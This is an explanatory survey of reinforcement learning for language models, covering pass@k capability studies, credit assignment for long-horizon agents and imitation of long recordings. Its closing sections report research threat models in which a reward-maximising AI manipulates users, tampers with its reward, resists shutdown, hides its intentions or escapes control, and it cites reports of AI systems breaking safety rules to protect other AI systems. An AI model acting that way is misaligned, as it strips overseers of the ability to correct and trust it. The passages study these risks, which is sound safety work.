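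Du and colleagues reached a similar result on grade-school word problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 problems that the model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after RL. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. For these problems, RL made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. However, the set is small and easy, and the result does not show what RL does on problems that the original model almost never solves.

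Supervised learning can produce part of this gain without RL. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters logic questions and collected those that a model failed at first but solved in at least one of eight further attempts. They then trained the model on one of its own correct answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 50.3% to 62.6% on one test. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.3 points, because it solved few of its failed questions on the extra attempts. These results fit the view that RL amounts to copying selected data, and they show that such copying helps little when the model has few correct answers to select.

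The study by Cai and colleagues tried to get past that limit. They tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Ordinary RL changed average pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points. Their own method repeated three steps:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solves.
2. Train it on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model.
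3. Apply GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. Of the 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Thirty-eight cases that had been solvable no longer were.

The curriculum did extend what these models could solve, but not through RL alone. The teacher's solutions introduced the new approaches, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without RL, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. The starting scores also raise doubts. Before training, one of the five models, a distilled reasoning model, solved 15.2% of the problems in the MATH500 test on its first attempt, whereas DeepSeek had measured 92.8% for an older distilled model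 of similar size. The test may have cut off long answers, in which case part of the gain may come from learning to finish in time.

The effects of ordinary RL also vary widely around the average. Ordinary RL raised one model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, and lowered another's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The first result is hard to reconcile with the claim that RL never widens a model's range. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL did widen it.

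Pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability because it usually checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A base model can therefore get credit for a problem at large k without producing any valid reasoning.

Whether RL gives a language model new abilities also depends on what counts as new. A model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in a sense it can already produce every solution. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then succeeds once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. If RL on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 35% of the time. It has only become more reliable at each step, but for any user it can now do something new. AlphaGo Zero improved gradually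 in this way, with the help of search, from random to superhuman play, so RL in general is not limited to the level of skill it starts from.

### How far the small-model results reach

The 2026 studies used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and mostly short training runs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", but the book also draws on experiments with one or a few graphics processors. These results describe what RL usually does for a small model trained with little compute, and they are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger that train for much longer.

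DeepSeek's experiments suggest that larger models benefit more from RL. In early tests, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on AIME through RL, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters made substantial gains. Qwen2-Math-7B later succeeded despite its small size, which its specialised pretraining in mathematics may explain. How much RL could add depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

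All these studies also use problems where the model writes an answer and a program checks it within seconds. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and the table shows a much smaller gain there than in mathematics.

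## 2024 to 2026: agents trained on the results of long tasks

In most of the RL described so far for language models, an attempt ended when the model gave its answer. An agent instead acts, sees what happens and acts again. It might search a program's files, edit one, run the tests and read the error messages. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results, and each exchange is called a turn. In agentic RL, a model learns from many such attempts, usually with a single outcome reward at the end of each.

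### One score for a hundred turns

*From Reasoning to Agentic* gives typical lengths for a model's attempt at a task. A model may write 10,000 to 30,000 tokens to solve a hard competition problem in mathematics. Agents often take 10 to 100 turns, and an attempt can total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up for fixing software bugs, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so when an agent fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, it penalizes the dozens of correct calls that follow just as much. Averaging over many attempts reduces these scoring errors, but long attempts take more compute, so a training run can include fewer of them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that researchers throughout the field try to score the steps along the way, because a single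 final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

### Records that can't show whether an action helped

*From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that when the records of past attempts leave out something that influenced both the action and the result, it can be impossible to determine from them which actions mattered, however careful the analysis.

Imagine the records of an engineer who looks after a server. A warning light is on half the time, but the records don't mention it. The engineer restarts the server exactly when the light is on, and every task succeeds. Two different worlds would produce these records:

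| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Light on, restart (in the records) | Success | Success |
| Light on, no restart | Failure | Success |
| Light off, restart | Success | Failure |
| Light off, no restart (in the records) | Success | Success |
| Success rate if the engineer always restarts | 100% | 50% |
| Success rate if the engineer never restarts | 50% | 100% |

Restarting raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in world A and lowers it by 50 in world B. The records from the two worlds are identical, so nobody can tell from them whether restarting helps or harms.

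A researcher can measure an action's effect on the outcome by restoring the exact situation before the action, trying both the action and an alternative, letting the same policy finish each attempt, and averaging the difference over many repetitions. Feeding the same text back to the model isn't enough if files or web pages have changed, and many real environments can't be returned to an earlier state.

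The proof describes a worst case, because the engineer could see a light that the records omit. An agent that chooses using only the recorded text can't respond to such a light. If it reached the same point many times and tried both actions, comparing their results would be fair. However, long histories seldom repeat exactly, so the methods below all rely on some approximation.

### A learned judge

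One approach is to train a second model to score intermediate steps. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one, called a process reward model, on 800,000 human ratings of steps in mathematical solutions. When used to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Tan, Yang and colleagues object that human ratings are expensive and that process reward models can be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that if the scoring model used in training and the test used afterwards rest on the same wrong idea of progress, the test won't reveal the error.

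A critic can be trained without human ratings, because it learns to predict the final score. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a critic to train a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a command-line terminal, for more than 300 turns in some tasks. Each task had automatic checks, and the final score was the number of checks passed divided by 20. The advantage of each action was the final score minus the critic's prediction just before that action.

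Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.5 until the agent makes a wrong call at turn 3, then predicts 0.1, and the attempt scores 0. The advantage is −0.5 for turns 1 to 3 and −0.1 for every later turn. The later turns get a much smaller penalty, but the two correct turns before the mistake get the same penalty as the mistake. A one-step TD error would single out turn 3, with a value of −0.4, but training would then depend much more on the critic's accuracy.

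An untrained critic made training noisier because its errors varied about 35 times as much as the scores it was meant to predict. After Yang and colleagues trained the critic separately on other terminal tasks, its predictions accounted for 71% to 86% of the variation in scores.

RL started from a version of the model already trained with supervised learning on selected attempts. The next table shows the results on three sets of terminal tasks. The first two columns give the share of tasks completed, and the last gives an average score that includes partial credit.

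| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8% | 20.0% | 18.9 |
| After supervised training | 49.4% | 28.3% | 23.6 |
| After RL | 64.0% | 38.0% | 27.9 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where RL added 14.6 points and supervised training added 5.6. But on the benchmark with the longest tasks, where delayed results should matter most, RL added slightly less than supervised training (4.3 points compared with 4.7), although that benchmark has only 46 tasks.

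An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the supervised model. This suggests that partial credit helped, but the earlier run also used different tasks, an untrained critic and a starting model without the supervised training. Partial credit also had a drawback in experiments with a smaller model, where the agent's attempts kept getting longer as it tried to pass more checks.

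### Hindsight credit

A second approach compares how probable an action was when the agent took it with how probable it is once we know that the attempt succeeded:

hindsight ratio = P(action | state, success) / P(action | state)

By Bayes' rule, the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance of success before it. In the two-step task, suppose success means receiving the reward of 5 and the agent chooses at random in both states. It succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, and every successful attempt begins with PREPARE. The hindsight ratio for PREPARE is 1/0.5 = 2, so PREPARE doubles the chance of success, from 25% to 50%. The ratio for QUICK is 0.

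The difficulty is to estimate the top half of the fraction for an agent that acts in words. Tan and colleagues developed a method called HCAPO, which uses the language model itself:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each whole attempt.
2. The model sees the successful outcome in its prompt and calculates how probable each of its earlier actions is, given that outcome.
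3. HCAPO divides each of these probabilities by their average over the attempt. Actions above the average get more credit for the final reward, and those below it get less.
4. It adds this step-level credit to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it ignores any step-level credit that is negative.

Step 3 departs from the theory, which divides an action's probability once the outcome is known by its probability before. Suppose a successful attempt contains an obvious action, whose probability is 0.9 both before and after, and an inspired one, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The theory gives ratios of 1 and 5. HCAPO instead divides both later probabilities by their average, 0.7, and gets 1.29 and 0.71, so it gives more credit to the obvious action. How often this happens depends on the task.

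Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away, and WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The table gives success rates. GiGPO, a method published in 2025, compares actions that the agent took from the same observed situation in different attempts.

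| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

HCAPO improved on GRPO by 8 to 14 points, but on ALFWorld it was almost level with GiGPO, which doesn't use hindsight. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little. The table also shows that a learned critic, which PPO uses, isn't always better than GRPO's whole-attempt credit. PPO did much worse than GRPO with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one.

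HCAPO also shortened the agent's attempts at WebShop tasks, from about 7.8 steps with GRPO to 5.8. This fits HCAPO's aim of giving less credit to unnecessary actions.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra calculation in step 2. They merge all the attempts at a task into one map of situations and use it to estimate the chance of success from each. The credit for a step is

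log(chance of success afterwards) − log(chance of success before)

For PREPARE in the example above, this is log 0.5 − log 0.25, or about 0.69. This quantity closely resembles a TD error, but it is calculated from a table of past attempts instead of a trained critic's estimates. GraphHCA beat GRPO by up to 24.6 points on ALFWorld and the best other step-level method by up to 4.7. The derivation assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation, and the method needs situations that recur in several attempts. Both conditions are more likely to hold in a simulated household than on the open web.

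### Mixing credit for the attempt with credit for the step

Step-level credit is more specific than credit for the whole attempt, but it may rest on only two or three comparable cases, while whole-attempt credit is always available. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, a method that mixes the two in different proportions at each step.

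GACA first measures how surprising each of the agent's responses was, using the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. It divides this by the average for the attempt to get a number c, so c = 2 means twice as surprising as usual. The weight on step-level credit is

w = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1

and the advantage is (1 − w) × whole-attempt advantage + w × step-level advantage.

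Suppose a failed attempt has a whole-attempt advantage of −0.6, but one of its steps did better than other actions from the same situation and has a step-level advantage of +1. If the response was routine, with c = 0.4, then w = 0.6 and the step's combined advantage is 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 1 = +0.36. If the response was surprising, with c = 2, then w = 1 and the combined advantage is +1. The step-level advantage gets more weight when the response is surprising, on the reasoning that such a response often marks a point where the agent had real alternatives worth comparing.

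With the same two Qwen2.5 models, GACA reached 96.9% and 98.2% on ALFWorld, and 81.0% and 83.6% on WebShop. The control experiments with the smaller model on ALFWorld are more informative:

| Credit used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.9% |
| Step level only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled at random within each attempt | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

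The method in the first row is close to GRPO, whose published result was 72.8%, so more than half of GACA's apparent 24-point gain over GRPO must come from other parts of the set-up. These may include longer training and choosing the best of 60 checkpoints. Most of the remaining gain comes from mixing the two kinds of credit. Adapting the mixture adds 3.8 points, some of which could be luck because there was only one training run per model size.

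These benchmarks are also short by the standards of agentic RL. In these tests, an ALFWorld attempt lasts at most 50 steps and a WebShop attempt at most 15. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks, in which an agent searches a large document collection to answer a difficult question. When the agent's history grows too long, the model replaces it with a summary that cites the turns containing the most important evidence. Those citations determine the credit, but a model could cite everything, so the training program checks them against other attempts at the same question. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar search, that search gets extra credit. If only failed attempts cite it, it gets an extra penalty.

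On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of such questions, Self-Credit raised the scores of Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters by about 37 points each. It beat the next-best RL method by 8.5 points on the smaller model and 5.6 on the larger. The test had only 83 questions, so the 8.5-point lead amounts to about seven questions.

### Does RL widen what an agent can do?

For single answers, the evidence was mixed on whether RL gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable. Tool use might be different, because some problems can't be solved by trying again from the start. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director and then search for that name, so repeated attempts with one search each would not be enough.

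Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured success in two dimensions. PASS@(k,T) is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts of up to T rounds of tool use each. They tested k from 1 to 64 and T from 0 to 5 on three sets of 100 problems:

- mathematics problems, with no tools
- comparison questions, which need two independent searches
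- bridge questions, in which the second search depends on the result of the first

For each question, the agent searched a collection of ten paragraphs, of which two were relevant.

Zhai and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first had no further training. The second had supervised training on example solutions to 200 questions, which they built from the question set's notes on which facts support each answer. The third was trained with GRPO on the same 200 questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set contained comparison and bridge questions but no mathematics. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches where the agent had a search tool.

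| Problems | Original | Supervised | RL | Gained and lost by RL, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

With one attempt at each bridge question, the original model scored 36.3% and the RL model 33.5%. The RL model moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for single answers. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL widened the range of problems the agent could solve, while supervised training narrowed it.

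The first conclusion rests on small numbers. If RL made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Solving a problem "at least once" also depends partly on luck. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64, so a problem can switch from unsolved to solved with no change in the model. On the mathematics problems, RL gained three and lost three, so the lists differed without any overall improvement.

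The RL model's worse performance with one attempt is also odd, because GRPO's reward measures single-attempt success. The RL model averaged 45.5 different search sequences per problem, slightly more than the original model's 40.1. More variety could raise success over 64 attempts without the agent having learned a new skill.

The evidence for a difference between RL and supervised training is stronger. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the supervised model didn't, while the supervised model solved only one that the RL model didn't. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The supervised model produced an average of only 14.7 different sequences per problem, so it had largely replaced its own varied approaches with the pattern in its training examples.

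Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as reweighting, meaning that RL makes some of the model's existing strategies more common. Performance levelled off after two searches in a chain for both the RL agent and the original model. They attribute most of the improvement to how the agent reasons about what it finds, because the original model was worse at predicting the RL model's reasoning than its searches. But free-form reasoning is usually less predictable than a short search query, and when they combined one model's searches with the other's reasoning, the differences were within the margin of error.

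### TerminalHorizon: long tasks learned by imitation

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, reached a very different result with supervised training. They argue that the recordings used in earlier work were too short to show how an agent gathers evidence, changes its plan and corrects mistakes. Their system, TerminalHorizon, creates longer ones:

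1. AI agents research a piece of professional work and turn it into a task with its own files, tools and automatic checks.
2. Another agent, which didn't help to build the task, tries to solve it. If the files already contain part of the solution, the system rebuilds the task so that the solver has to do that work.
3. The system adds requirements that depend on the earlier results, so the task becomes longer but keeps the same goal.

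This produced 1,535 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a much stronger model, attempted each one twice, and Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of the recordings. The average recording had 52.8 turns, compared with 15.6 for the longest of the nine other data sets they examined. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to predict the stronger model's actions. It improved on all 12 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
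|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| VitaBench (service tasks) | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Training on the same recordings raised a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by about 15 points. Yang and colleagues appear to have started from the same model. Their supervised training added 5.6 points, and RL brought the total gain to 20.2. The two teams may have used different test settings, but the comparison suggests that better recordings can provide much of the gain that might otherwise be credited to RL.

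Zou and colleagues seem to have kept many failed attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded only half the time in a sample of 100 tasks, yet they kept 93% of all the recordings. So the gain can't come mainly from selecting successes, as it does when a model is trained to imitate only the attempts with the highest returns. A long recording of a failure can still show good ways to investigate a problem.

Reward may have contributed earlier. DeepSeek used RL to train R1 and probably used it for this later model too. If so, Qwen learned by imitation some habits that the DeepSeek model had learned from results. Qwen3.5-27B was also a capable reasoning model before this training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can acquire long-task skills without RL of its own, but not that those skills could have arisen without any RL at all.

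The quality of the examples may explain why supervised training helped in TerminalHorizon but hurt in the study by Zhai and colleagues. Their 200 examples were constructed solutions that went straight to the right paragraphs, while the TerminalHorizon recordings include wrong turns and corrections. TerminalHorizon doesn't report success over many attempts, so it's unclear whether the model lost some of its variety.

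Training on more of each recording doesn't always produce a better agent. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how much of each recording the model learned from. Models trained only on short openings tended to stop too early, and those trained on very long stretches tended to continue when they should have stopped. Models trained on the first 12,000 tokens solved more tasks than those trained on 16,000. To address this, they trained on short openings first, then added only the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. With half as many long recordings, the number was 122.

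### QwenGyre: attempts that last for hours

Building a whole software project from a written description can take an agent several hours. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba used RL on such tasks. The main engineering problem was that expensive processors stood idle until slow attempts finished.

The training compared 16 attempts at each task, so it needed all 16 scores before it could calculate any advantage. With a 122-billion-parameter model, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average, but the slowest in each group took 2.96. If all the processors run attempts and then switch to training together, most of them sit idle while the last few attempts finish. If engineers reserve some processors for training, those sit idle until enough attempts are complete.

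QwenGyre moves processors from running attempts to training as the attempts finish, and moves them back afterwards. Each switch takes a few seconds, and the remaining attempts continue on other processors without interruption. Training Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, for 48 steps took 75 hours, compared with 91 and 135 hours for the two simpler arrangements.

A long attempt also produces several sequences of text, because the agent summarises its history when its context window is full, hands parts of the work to copies of itself, and retries steps that fail. QwenGyre stores these sequences as a tree, selects up to five branches from each attempt, and trains the model only once on any text they share. It also scores unfinished work when time runs out, so an attempt that completed most of a project can score higher than one that achieved nothing.

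The Qwen 3.8 model improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on NL2RepoBench, a benchmark of such projects. QwenGyre used none of the step-level methods described above. It gave every selected branch the advantage of the whole attempt, even though an attempt involved hundreds of exchanges and around 700,000 tokens. Whole-attempt credit can therefore still improve a very large model on tasks that last for hours, if the company can pay for enough attempts. The 48 training steps, with 32 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, amount to 24,576 attempts. RL wasn't compared with supervised training on recordings of similar projects, so it isn't clear whether RL was the most efficient way to achieve the gain.

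### Learning without a reset

All these agents learn from separate attempts. For example, Yang and colleagues gave each attempt a new simulated computer and deleted it afterwards. A person at work doesn't restart the same task 16 times from the same point, and decisions made one month affect the problems that come up the next.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI agents should learn from one continuing stream of experience. They believe human data are running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and can't contain discoveries people haven't yet made. Their main example is AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by RL. They also imagine a health assistant that follows a person's sleep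 and exercise for months and uses measurements such as resting heart rate to learn which advice works. They contrast rewards based on such measurements with human ratings, in which a person judges an action before seeing its effects.

AlphaProof supports only part of this argument. It shows that a system can go beyond human examples by learning from results, but it could attempt problems repeatedly, and a computer checked every proof. A health assistant would get one slow, noisy history per person. If the person's heart rate fell, the cause might be the assistant's advice, a holiday or a change of medicine.

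A continuing stream would also prevent an agent from making several attempts from the same starting point. Most of the methods in this section, including GRPO, HCAPO, GACA and QwenGyre, need to compare such attempts. Yang and colleagues made only one attempt per task in each step, but they could do so because the critic had learned from many other tasks. In a single stream, the comparison between what happened and what might have happened would depend entirely on a critic. Arora and colleagues proved that no online learner can guarantee good results if its first choice can have permanent consequences. Neural networks also tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which matters more when learning never stops.

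Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a goal such as getting fitter, and that the system would learn which measurements to combine into a reward, adjusting them if the user was dissatisfied. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that this doesn't solve a basic problem, which is that a sufficiently capable agent could get more reward by manipulating the user or the measurements than by helping. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents act for long periods. They also think continued learning could make agents safer, because an agent could notice that people are unhappy with its behaviour and change it, whereas a system with fixed weights could not.

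## 2022 to 2026: whether reward training is what makes a system an agent

Byrnes's warning that a capable agent might manipulate its reward is part of a broader argument that RL is more dangerous than other kinds of training. Because the return depends on the situations an agent reaches later, RL strengthens any action that leads to more reward, even if the designer never intended it. If the surest way to get reward is to control its source, a sufficiently capable system trained this way may come to seek that control.

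### Why a reward maximiser might resist its operators

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider an advanced system whose objective is to maximise its reward in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*. They argue that if its operators withhold that reward at some point, the system has a strong incentive "to take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity".

Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per step by doing its job. It could take control of its reward after 100 steps of preparation that earn nothing, and would then receive 1 at every step. If the attempt failed, its operators would shut it down. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, doing the job is worth 60 and taking control is worth at most 36.6, even if success is certain. With γ = 0.999, doing the job is worth 600 and a successful attempt about 905, so the attempt is worthwhile if it has more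 than a 66% chance of success. The incentive therefore depends on how much the objective values distant rewards and how capable the agent is.

Cohen and colleagues accordingly focus on long-term planning agents, which include RL agents and any other system that plans towards distant goals. They doubt that tests would reveal the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that a test of whether a system would escape human control may also give it the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and enforcing the ban through mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to build them.

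Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* how control of the reward could become a goal. They compare an RL agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but, once grown, can take the fish from its trainer. An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so a system that understood its own training could work out that writing a high number there would earn it more reward than any amount of honest work. To keep the number high, it would have to stop people from switching it off, and until it could do that, it would have to hide its intentions.

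This reasoning shows what maximising reward would require, but a trained network may not be maximising reward. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe an agent that learned by RL to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. RL had produced a policy that pursued neither the coin nor the reward for collecting it. Bengio and colleagues expect a smarter agent that understands where its reward comes from to conclude that maximising reward requires tampering with it. So far they can cite only weak forms of tampering, in situations that researchers set up to allow it.

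### Imitation as a second source of agency

Bengio and colleagues don't think avoiding RL would be enough. People have goals and sometimes deceive others to achieve them, so a model that learns to continue human writing also learns to write as someone with goals would. A prompt may evoke a character who wants to survive, even if it never mentions survival. Imitation doesn't limit the system to human ability either, because it learns from millions of writers, it can use tools, and many copies of it can run at once.

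*AI Safety* (2026) applies this idea to reports of AI systems that broke safety rules to protect other AI systems. Such behaviour doesn't obviously help with the user's task, so imitated human loyalty could explain it better than the pursuit of reward. This conjecture is hard to test on commercial models because companies usually train each one first on human text and then by RL.

### Scientist AI

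Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without having goals. It could suggest hypotheses to researchers, or check actions that AI agents propose and block those too likely to cause harm. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that while current language models learn to predict the next token, this system would learn to predict whether the next statement is true.

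*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the design and addresses imitation and reward separately. The training data would distinguish facts from claims to prevent imitation. For example, the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" would become a record that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. The predictor would have to explain why the person wrote the sentence, and one possible explanation would be that it is true.

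Training would ignore the consequences of the predictor's answers, so that it has no incentive to influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, could cause customers to withdraw their money. If engineers rewarded the predictor when its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make forecasts that help cause the events they predict. The proposed predictor trains on a fixed set of data. Engineers would also not be allowed to choose between versions of it by comparing the accuracy of their published forecasts.

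The paper's main theorem says that

chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favours those errors. The guarantee depends on both estimates, and it doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that use the predictor as a component.

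Much of this remains to be built. The 2026 paper specifies what converting text into facts and claims must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the system, describes experiments that could test the theory's assumptions. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page instead examines whether existing language models can detect noise that researchers add to their internal activity. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from that November, describes the system as still being built.

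The 2025 paper also acknowledges that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out the action, reporting what happened and asking again. The planner in the two-step task works the same way. Neither system would need to learn from reward to act towards a distant result.

### Turner's objection

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Alex Turner (2023), an AI safety researcher, argues that the word "agent" has made the link between RL and agency look stronger than it is. RL researchers were already calling their programs "agents" in 1995, long before anyone could ask which training methods cause a large neural network to plan. RL is a way of calculating changes to a network's weights. It produces a policy, and whether that policy plans or pursues a goal depends on how it works inside.

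In the earlier REINFORCE example, one successful attempt raised the preference for PREPARE by 0.225. Behaviour cloning with a step size of 0.45 would raise it by the same amount (0.45 × 0.5) after training on a record of someone choosing PREPARE. The resulting policies would be identical, so nobody could tell from the weights which method had produced them.

Turner considers several reasons to think that RL favours agency. RL can reinforce behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. The policy's actions also determine what data it learns from next, which might encourage behaviour that extends over time. Turner finds neither reason strong, but still leans towards the view that RL combines abilities from pretraining into goal-directed behaviour. Turner objects to treating this view as true by definition, and warns that a model trained only to predict text could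 also seek power.

A reviewer on the forum where Turner published the post replied that the objection goes too far. The reviewer defined an agent as something that learns how its environment works, plans towards a goal and carries out the plan. A complete RL system, including its training algorithm, fits this definition fairly well, because it learns from experience and its policy serves as the plan. A policy with frozen weights may not fit, since it can fail completely in an unfamiliar environment. To count as an agent by itself, it would have to keep learning while in use.

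Some language-model agents adapt without changing their weights. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) explains that current agents adapt mainly by storing experiences and rewriting their own instructions, which they then read as part of their input. This ability may come from RL, from pretraining or from the software around the model, so the reviewer's definition doesn't settle which kind of training matters.

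### Acting over many steps without reward training

The claim that RL makes a system an agent can mean that the system needs RL to discover long-term behaviour, that it needs RL to carry out such behaviour, or that RL makes it want the results. Each meaning needs different evidence.

Prompting alone can make a language model carry out a task over many steps. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, which they tested with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained one or two worked examples that alternated written thoughts with actions and their results. PaLM then wrote a thought and an action for a new task, a program carried out the action and added the result to the text, and PaLM continued from there.

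On the household tasks in ALFWorld, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without written thoughts and 37% for an earlier program trained by imitation. On the shopping tasks in WebShop, ReAct succeeded 40% of the time, compared with about 29% for earlier programs, whether trained by imitation alone or by imitation followed by RL. A thought such as "I should look for a knife first" allowed PaLM to keep track of a goal that would take more than one action to reach.

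RL can still make an agent more reliable. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the larger of the models trained with GRPO did better than PaLM on both benchmarks, despite being far smaller. Its pretraining also differed from PaLM's, so RL doesn't explain the whole difference.

Supervised learning can also transfer long-term behaviour from a model that learned it by RL. This happened with DeepSeek's distilled models for mathematical reasoning, and probably with TerminalHorizon for work in a command-line terminal. The transfer can require little data. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written reasoning from one of Google's reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where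 it would have stopped.

These students copied behaviour that their teachers already had, and ReAct drew on plans that people had written down. None of them shows that a system could discover long-term behaviour that isn't in any records. AlphaGo Zero discovered such behaviour by learning from wins and losses, with the help of search. Zhai and colleagues' RL-trained agents also solved some multi-search questions that their supervised agents missed, though the numbers were small.

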